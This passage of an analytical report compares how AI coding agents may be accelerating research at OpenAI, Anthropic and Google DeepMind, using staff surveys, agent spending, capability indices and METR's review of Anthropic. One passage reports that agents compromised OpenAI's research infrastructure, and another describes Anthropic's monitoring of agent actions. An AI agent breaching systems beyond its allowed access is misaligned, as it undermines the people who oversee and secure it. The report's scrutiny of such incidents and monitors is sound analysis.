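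Anthropic's other evidence comes from a survey of its staff on how they used Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the survey as part of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk related to automated research, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

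In the March poll, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as without AI. For the system card of Mythos Preview (the safety document that accompanies the model), Anthropic also estimated how much of its progress came from AI's research work. This requires separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed, as METR (2026) explains in a July note on measuring research agents. Anthropic concluded that the uplift from AI was still roughly ten times too small to double its pace of progress. Google DeepMind reached a somewhat similar conclusion in October, but the two labs don't share a definition of significant acceleration, so this doesn't show that Google DeepMind is half a year behind.

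### Which figures can be compared

METR also ran its own survey between February and April 2026, asking 349 researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work. On average, they reported that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's digest of METR's findings. This average covers the whole group, so it can't be used to rank the labs, but it gives some idea of how technical workers rate AI's effect on the value of their work rather than the volume.

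| Group | Figure | What it measures | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August; 5.7 per researcher in October | How long agents run | OpenAI's own past |
| OpenAI | More than $600 a day in August; $2,400 in October | AI use by the median researcher, at list prices | OpenAI's own past, if prices stayed similar |
| OpenAI | 23% in March; 46% in October | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish on their own | OpenAI's own past, if the mix of tasks stayed similar |
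| OpenAI | 40% of headcount | What 101 staff would give up for three months of frontier agents | Other surveys, very loosely |
| Google | 75% in April | Share of the company's new code that AI generates | Anthropic's share of code, loosely |
| Google DeepMind | No significant end-to-end acceleration, October | The lab's own judgement of its whole research process | Anthropic's spring estimate, very loosely |
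| Anthropic | More than 80% in May | Share of merged code that Claude writes | Google's share of code, loosely |
| Anthropic | Less than 1% in February; 26% in August | Share of research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic's own past |
| Anthropic | 4 times, March | How much more 130 research staff think they produce | Other surveys, very loosely |
| METR's respondents | 1.6 to 2.1 times, February to April | How much more valuable 349 technical workers think AI makes their work | Other surveys, very loosely |

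The two shares of code are the closest thing to a direct comparison between labs, and they show no clear difference. Google's share was 75% in April and had been rising by about four points a month, so timing could explain most of the gap between it and the other lab's share of just over 80% in May.

The surveys seem to show a bigger difference, but self-reports are so unreliable that it could come entirely from the wording of the questions. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of 4 times when asked how much they produce, while the OpenAI survey, which asked what people would give up to keep AI, implies a gain of about 1.67 times. People who use AI for many extra jobs of little value could truthfully report producing 4 times as much and still refuse to give up half their colleagues to keep it. METR's question about value also produced answers well below 4.

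The figures for agent-hours, spending, task success and AI-led work each come from a single lab, so they can't be used to rank labs. A common measure looks feasible, because OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation scale. Both labs could have the same outside raters judge the same tasks. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators who would monitor metrics like its own, and they would be well placed to judge those tasks if other labs also gave them access.

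### Why gains could differ

The most obvious reason some labs would gain more is that their internal models are better, and there is some evidence for this. Willison describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending stays at around $150 a day from June into July, then climbs to about $600 by late August. If he is right that staff had just got Astra, people give AI far more work when a better model arrives.

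Unless they had private access to something much better, Google DeepMind's researchers spent the summer with weaker coding agents than OpenAI's. Google's Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at the end of September, level with Astra, but the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored only 41 and 30. Nobody outside the lab knows when its researchers first got Argon. If their agents were weaker, that didn't stop them from building a model that matched Astra on the index.

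Computing power is another plausible reason some labs gain more, but so far it is supported only by arguments, such as Mink's point about large budgets for agents. No rival has published spending per researcher to compare with OpenAI's. Running agents also leaves fewer chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab that moves a tenth of its experiment compute to agents slows its algorithmic progress by 4.6% unless researcher uplift rises by at least 9% to make up for it. Going from no agent to one good agent probably raises a researcher's uplift by well over 9%, but it is less clear that going from twenty agents to forty raises it enough.

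Coding agents can get further without help on code that is easy to test, because they can find their own mistakes by running a reliable test after every change. The gap between 79% and 25% at OpenAI is good evidence that gains depend on the type of work, and testing may be part of the explanation. A check on a training run often has a clear answer, while inference code has to be both correct and fast, and some faults appear only under heavy load. We can only guess whether one lab's codebase is easier to test than another's.

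Staff skill could matter too. Within OpenAI, where people have much the same tools, the top tenth of users spent more than 11 times as much as the median in August. METR's estimates for its own staff varied just as widely. Some of this variation must come from differences in people's work rather than their skill. Labs also recruit from much the same pool, so large individual differences needn't make the labs themselves very different.

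The only evidence on review practice is Chen and Stratton's finding about bottlenecks at ordinary software firms, which suggests that a lab that reviews code faster should keep more of the benefit of coding agents. Google has engineers approve AI-generated code, and Anthropic has Claude check each change first. Neither has published how long code waits for approval, so there is no way to tell which approach takes less time.

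The most direct evidence concerns security limits. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The restrictions on Astra followed in August.

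Anthropic's routine monitoring seems to hinder researchers much less. IT之家 reports that in August it blocked about 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about 0.002%. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. But these figures leave out any work that staff never give to agents because the rules forbid it. They also cover a month of normal operation, while OpenAI's cover the aftermath of a break-in. A similar incident at Anthropic could slow the company's research just as much.

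### Does heavier use mean faster research?

If more use of agents meant faster research, OpenAI's agent-hours would be a rough gauge of its speed, and outsiders could ask other labs for theirs. There is some reason to think the two are linked. Researchers presumably run more agents because they find them useful, and OpenAI ran a record number of experiments in August as its use of Codex grew, though its compute was growing too.

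Heavy use can also be a sign of inefficient agents. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Argon and Astra earned the same score, but Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, 2.3 times as many as Astra's 27,000. Failed attempts also increase use. If researchers repeat a task until an agent succeeds, and each attempt is independent, an agent with a 23% success rate needs 4.3 attempts on average and one with a 46% success rate needs 2.2. The worse agent would use twice as much computing power to finish the same work.

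OpenAI's summer shows that a lab's spending on agents can rise while an important part of its research falls. Median spending on agents roughly quadrupled between mid-July and late August. During part of that period, the new restrictions sharply reduced reinforcement learning. The agents didn't cause that fall, and the reorganisation might have taken longer without them. But anyone judging OpenAI's speed by its agent spending would have missed the disruption.

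Scientists in other fields report something similar. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and several universities surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, which would let them do about 1.2 times as much in a 40-hour week. They put most of the time back into research, but reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to verify. AI labs can automate more of their testing than a biology lab can, but the number of chips they have still limits how many ideas they can test.

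Heavier use is therefore weak evidence of faster research, even within one lab. Success on a fixed set of tasks would be better evidence, especially if the lab also recorded how much human time each success took. Reports of what agents have achieved are less useful than they look because, as METR warns, people mostly report successes. Measuring progress in the models avoids that problem, but the results come late. If OpenAI's extra spending in October sped up its research, the effect will show up in models it finishes months later.

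## Is any lab's rate of progress speeding up more than its rivals'?

Anthropic's rate of progress is probably speeding up more than its rivals', at least compared with its own past. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own research. But OpenAI seems to have sped up by a similar factor in 2024, so Anthropic may now be only slightly faster than OpenAI. Much of the evidence comes from capability indices, and each of the three labs maintains its own index.

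### How an index shows a speed-up

A capability index puts models that took different tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability score C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the simplest version, a model's expected result on a benchmark is

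expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Epoch AI infers the difficulties from how models that took several of the same benchmarks scored on each, rather than setting them by hand.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a score of 150 gets 50% of the questions right, a model at 160 gets 73%, one at 170 gets 88% and one at 180 gets 95%. Each 10-point step adds less accuracy than the last, so steady progress would look like a slowdown in the raw results.

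Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A rise of 14 points a year is therefore meaningful only when compared with other rates. If scores rose by 7 points a year for years and now rise by 14, the pace of progress has doubled, assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

Anthropic looks for a speed-up by fitting two straight lines to its scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the company's method, defines the slope ratio as the second slope divided by the first. A ratio of 2 means scores rise twice as fast after the chosen date as before it.

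With only a few models after the chosen date, a single jump can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a lab gains a point a month, then releases an unusually good model that adds 6 points at once, and afterwards gains a point a month again. Measured from just before the jump, its average gain is 2 points a month over six months, 1.5 over a year and 1.25 over two years.

Epoch AI guards against mistakes like this by fitting several kinds of curve and checking which best predicts data it held back. Using this method, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, including its own index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem to have caused the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model came out in September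 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full time at Anthropic. They reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released, although METR never asked to try those models. METR also knew the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful dates in the assessment because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

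METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence for a ratio of 1.9 over, say, 1.5.

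METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits the limit to well-specified tasks, and METR thinks the link between those tasks and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

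When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. A low score at the point where the two lines meet makes the first line too flat and the second too steep, and both errors raise the ratio. Suppose scores actually rose by 20 points in the twenty months to October 2025 and by 16.8 points in the next twelve, so that the monthly rate rose by a factor of 1.4. If the October score was 3 points too low, the measured rises would be 17 and 19.8 points, and the ratio would be 1.94.

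The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, rivals' scores overstate what their models can do, and including those scores makes the trend less accurate, so 1.9 is the better figure.

If the explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, some of its apparent speed-up never happened. If it is that rivals tune their models more heavily for public benchmarks, Anthropic really has nearly doubled its pace and is further ahead than those benchmarks suggest. Nobody outside the labs can check how heavily each one tunes its models, so the gap is a reason to take the 1.4 figure seriously but does not show that it is right.

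### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, 80% of the extra speed would mean that AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the pace is really only 1.4 times its earlier level, the same share would mean that AI alone raised it to 1.32 times. Reaching 1.8 would take a much larger labour uplift than reaching 1.32.

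Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed to any acceleration in the lab's progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the earlier trend already includes steady growth in staff, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the number or quality of researchers grew faster than before. A third researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an online thread about METR's data, highlights this third remark.

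METR rules out faster growth in training compute, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation for the acceleration, but it is less confident about what did cause it. Lorica also notes that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of METR's work on bottlenecks, among other things.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. It removed important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

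The missing evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so METR couldn't verify that division.

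### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of its overall pace, and it can meet this threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. The company's account of where it stands changed quickly during 2026.

In the spring, Anthropic thought the uplift from AI was about ten times too small. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have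 been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees about the early-warning threshold, which METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed. METR (2026) had raised a related objection in its review of the February risk report, saying that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research and had missed the possibility of a large acceleration well before that.

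On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic hasn't accepted, however, that its current models have already doubled its pace.

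The spring estimate now looks wrong. For it to have been right, the uplift from AI would have had to grow about tenfold in roughly half a year, but staff's informal ratings of how much AI multiplied their work rose only about threefold, from 4 to 12. More likely, doubling the pace takes much less uplift than Anthropic thought, as Greenblatt had argued.

### One jump or a steeper line

In April, there was a good case that Anthropic had made a single jump. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Anthropic's earlier trend at 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came later but was only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview could simply have been an unusually large model.

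A jump of 5.8 points on an otherwise unchanged trend would raise a year's progress from 13.6 points to 19.4, a factor of 1.43. The jump could therefore account for about half of the extra progress in METR's main estimate.

The case for a one-time jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, became weaker once METR had scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone could still argue for it by looking only at public models. The unreleased models that followed are too good to fit that explanation. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

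METR's scores are still consistent with a jump followed by faster growth. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that scores rose 1.63 times as fast afterward. The figure was 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to learn to use the new model and for the benefits to reach the next models. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

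| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

All these estimates put the ratio above 1, but they use much the same scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each used separate data. They also don't account for why Anthropic's smaller models seem to be improving faster than its larger ones. The line dprkay fitted to Anthropic's models outside the Mythos family rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both lines continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests this is partly because Anthropic distils Mythos into its smaller models, which lets them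 catch up. Some of the smaller models' recent rise would then be a one-off gain.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's General Capability Index rose along a nearly straight line through September 2026. That fits the lab's finding in October of no significant end-to-end acceleration in its research. Gemini 4 Argon lies above the line, but one model is weak evidence of a faster pace, especially when it belongs to a larger class than the Flash models that came just before it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised the same difficulty, and a lasting change there looked likely only after several later models.

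AI could also be contributing to Google DeepMind's progress even if the lab's index rises in a straight line. Improvements get harder to find, so a lab may need more research effort every year just to keep its scores rising at the same rate. If AI is supplying that extra effort, the lab's progress would have slowed without it.

OpenAI also has an index, the "OpenAI ECI", which its November account of its research lists as a measure of output alongside lines of code changed and experiments run. The index is the most relevant of these measures because it measures the models that research produces. In September, OpenAI had cautioned that its overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for coding and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

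Epoch AI's public index scores OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on one scale, so it can help show whether one lab is speeding up more than the other. OpenAI's own index can only show whether OpenAI is speeding up. After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used Epoch's index to compare the two labs in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic was slightly faster than OpenAI before these changes, so it is slightly faster again now.

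### Do the results conflict?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their indices differently, and several of the differences could produce part of the gap between Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 and Google DeepMind's straight line. Taken at face value, the gap implies a very large advantage for Anthropic. If the two labs had once moved at the same pace, Anthropic would now gain almost eleven months on Google DeepMind every year, or almost five if its ratio were 1.4.

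The choice of benchmarks can change whether a model appears to be ahead of trend. Anthropic's index, AECI, relies mostly on the company's internal tests. Its scores are only loosely linked to those on Epoch AI's index, so the notes on Anthropic's method warn against comparing the two directly. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, while AECI put it well ahead. A lab's internal tests may favor its own models, particularly if its researchers use the same tests to decide which ideas to keep.

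Old benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, because small errors in accuracy can then become large errors on the index. On the invented benchmark above, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points to a model's score, while going from 97% to 98% adds about 4. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Labs replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, but dprkay suggests that this may bias an index towards straight lines, since people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

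Even if everyone uses the same benchmarks, an index's scale affects whether progress appears to speed up. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 120 on one index, and 100, 110 and 129 on another. The first index shows steady progress, while the second shows progress in the second year at 1.9 times the earlier pace. Both rank the models in the same order, so the ranking can't show which index is right. That depends on how much harder the newest tests are than the older ones, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying assumptions of this kind. Google DeepMind's straight line could also curve under different assumptions.

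Changing the start date can make one lab's acceleration appear or disappear without affecting another's. In this invented example, loosely based on nostalgebraist's account, lab O's pace rises from 7 to 14 points a year at the start of September 2024, and lab N's rises from 8 to 16 at the start of October 2025. The table compares their pace in the following year with their pace in three earlier periods.

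| Earlier period | Lab O's ratio | Lab N's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| March 2024 to September 2025 | 1.2 | 2 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 1 | 2 |

A lab's lead depends on the labs' current slopes. N now gains 16 points a year and O gains 14, so in every row N is only 1.14 times as fast and would gain about 1.7 months a year on O. METR's earlier period is close to the one in the middle row, and anyone who used it for both labs would conclude that N had accelerated far more than O, but the current slopes would be the same.

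Unreleased models also affect the comparison. METR could date Anthropic's models by when staff got them, but outsiders have to date other labs' models by their release. If a lab changes how long it uses models privately before releasing them, its pace of progress can therefore seem to change. Suppose a lab improves steadily by 14 points a year, and one year it cuts the wait before release from four months to one. Its public models would show fifteen months of progress in that year, or 17.5 points. If the wait grew instead, its public models would not show some of the progress already made inside the lab.

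Labs' training compute may also grow at different rates. METR's finding rules out faster compute growth as the reason Anthropic sped up relative to its own past, but not as a reason it might be faster than a rival. Suppose training compute grows as fast as Epoch AI's figures for compute spending, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while both labs improve their methods fourfold a year. If an index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, Anthropic's score would rise 1.12 times as fast as OpenAI's (log 16 / log 12) with no advantage in research. That is most of the difference in the example of labs N and O, so an index alone isn't enough to separate the effect of methods from that of compute.

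The results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic could have sped up by 1.4 times or more while Google DeepMind kept a steady pace, or the two labs' progress over the year could have been much more similar than their indices suggest. An outside group could narrow the possibilities by running the same set of difficult, private benchmarks on each lab's internal models and dating each model by when staff first got access to it. METR has come close to doing this at one lab.

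### The sceptical reading

nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration when OpenAI's looked so similar. In 2024, agents were too weak to explain a doubling, and people attributed it to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic might have made the same change a year later. If AI were speeding up research everywhere, the industry's best scores should have accelerated a second time, to about four times their original pace. Instead, each lab seems to have doubled its pace once.

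METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores first began to rise faster. But its estimate of 80% applies to October 2026, when agents were much better and staff used them far more. It also argues that a lasting change looks more plausible than a single jump, given the scores of newer unreleased models.

That last argument works against a jump but not against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's change in 2024 was lasting too. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't settle the question either, because a lab can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the same rate as before. Anthropic removed the evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, such as METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

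On the sceptical reading, the advantage looks smaller and less lasting, because Anthropic was late to a method that OpenAI already had and its doubled pace mostly let it catch up. The gains from that method should also run out, since dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share may be impossible to double again. If this reading is right, Anthropic's slope should stop rising or start to fall. If coding agents are the cause, Anthropic's slope should keep getting steeper as they improve, and OpenAI's should steepen a second time, because its researchers use agents heavily too.

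## Can algorithmic progress be measured for a single lab?

Outsiders can't measure one lab's algorithmic progress well enough to tell whether it has sped up, but an inspector with access to the lab's records and some of its chips probably could. This matters for the dispute over Anthropic because coding agents mostly affect a lab's methods, while its models' scores also rise with training compute. The most thorough outside attempt covers 809 models and finds large differences in how much performance companies get from their compute. But it estimates each company's average efficiency, which gives little evidence of how fast any of them was improving.

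### Working backwards from scores

For most leading models, an outsider knows the score and the release date, and at best has an estimate of the training compute. Algorithmic progress is whatever part of the rise in scores compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, economists' name for the part of economic growth that is left over after they have counted growth in labour and capital. In the simplest model,

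capability = A × training compute

where A is the quality of the lab's methods, and capability is on a scale that would rise in proportion to compute if methods never changed. Dividing capability by compute gives A.

Any error in the compute estimate therefore becomes an error in A. Suppose a lab's methods really improve fourfold in a year. If the compute estimates for last year's model and this year's could each be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the measured improvement could be anywhere from none to sixteenfold. Errors of that size are easy to make. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, puts the model's training compute at about 10^27 operations, but that figure is speculation based on the company's total chip supply. The writer looked for reliable estimates for other recent models and found none.

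Outsiders can't safely assume that compute follows a smooth trend either. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and applied it to a smaller model. Anyone who assumed that OpenAI's compute had kept growing would have underestimated how much its methods had improved.

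### How much companies differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used statistics to separate companies' methods from their compute. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted a single equation to all the models:

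ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + model

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, a scale on which going from 50% to 73% is the same size of gain as going from 73% to 88%. β, estimated at 0.79, is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. Release dates are divided into three periods, and the period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures improvements that the whole field shares. The company term is the same for all of one company's models and captures whatever makes them better or worse than their compute and release dates would predict. The model term is the part of each model's result that the other terms don't explain.

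To turn a company term into a compute multiplier, we can ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

multiplier = 10^(company term / β)

Microsoft's term is 1.41. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60. Its models scored as if Microsoft had trained them with about 60 times as much compute as the small developers in the baseline used. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's term of 0.28 gives a multiplier of 2.3.

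Across all the models, differences between companies explain 14–18% of the variation in performance, and up to 34% in some narrower samples. Compute explains about a third, and differences specific to individual models explain nearly half. Between the first period and the last, progress shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Within the same company, even after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

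At the frontier, compute matters much more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to it. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. That growth added 2.9 in log-odds, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was less efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to stay dominant unless it has better access to compute than its rivals.

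This supports the view that compute matters more than tools, but less strongly than the percentages suggest, because a 5,000-fold increase in compute would outweigh almost any other factor. Labs competing at the same time have much more similar amounts of compute. If one lab has twice as much as another, a private multiplier of 2 at the smaller lab is enough to cancel the difference.

The compute figures for large proprietary models are also estimates made by outsiders. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. When Mertens and colleagues left out models whose compute figures came from such estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

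### Why a company's average isn't its speed

Mertens and colleagues estimate one term per company for the whole two and a half years, so two companies moving in opposite directions can get the same result. Suppose company A's multiplier over small developers is 2, 4 and 8 in three successive periods, while company B's is 8, 4 and 2. If each releases one model per period, all of the same size, both get a company multiplier of 4. Company A is gaining on the field and company B is falling back, but that difference shows up only in the model terms. The study had too few models per company to test whether company terms changed over time.

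The averages are very uncertain for the labs that matter most here. The ranges below are calculated from the standard errors of the company terms, with β treated as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Company | Compute multiplier over small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2 to 19 |
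| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic could be hundreds of times as efficient as small developers, or several times less efficient. The order of the leading labs also depends on the sample. Among all 809 models, OpenAI gets 1.7 times as much out of its compute as Google. Among the 122 models from major developers, Google is ahead by a factor of 1.2. Among the 61 of those 122 models that used the most compute, OpenAI is ahead by a factor of 4.

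More data of the same kind would improve the estimates only slowly, because individual models vary so much. If the model-level multipliers roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles means that a typical model differs from its company's average by a factor of about 4. Suppose a lab releases ten models a year and its methods improve fourfold. Even with exact compute figures, an outsider comparing one year's average with the next could measure an improvement anywhere from 1.1-fold to 14-fold. With that much error, a doubling of the lab's pace would be hard to detect.

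Even the estimate for the whole field doesn't show a steady rate of progress. The shared multiplier was 7.8 in the second period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and 7.5 in the third. Taken at face value, these figures mean the field's methods made no progress between those periods, which is hard to believe.

The data also end too early to help settle the dispute about Anthropic, because coding agents did little research before March 2025. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models too, because they had no data on the compute those models use during reasoning. Their results therefore can't help decide whether agents or reinforcement learning caused the later acceleration.

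### What goes into a company's multiplier

Microsoft's multiplier is 26 times DeepSeek's. It would be surprising if Microsoft had been that far ahead in research, and a company can get a high multiplier in other ways. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce". In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a teacher model. If training the teacher took 10^25 operations and training the student took 10^23, the student looks very efficient because the calculation leaves out the operations used to train the teacher.

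The savings can be large. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, the small, early distilled language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. Ho also mentions Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic data (text written by other models). They are a likely reason for Microsoft's high multiplier, though the regression can't confirm it.

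Data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from big AI labs. Better data belongs in a lab's compute multiplier, but a lab can raise its multiplier by spending more on data, without doing research any faster. Agents may also help produce data, so it is hard to separate gains in the multiplier due to AI from those due to a bigger budget.

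A lab can also raise its multiplier by tuning its models for the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. The multiplier describes a lab's methods on one benchmark, so a lab could appear to speed up or slow down just by changing its priorities.

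Another weakness of the sample is that many of its models are modified versions of others, so it contains far fewer than 809 independently developed training recipes. Mertens and colleagues found training-data sizes for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the entries on the public leaderboard that supplied most of their data.

### Estimates for the whole field

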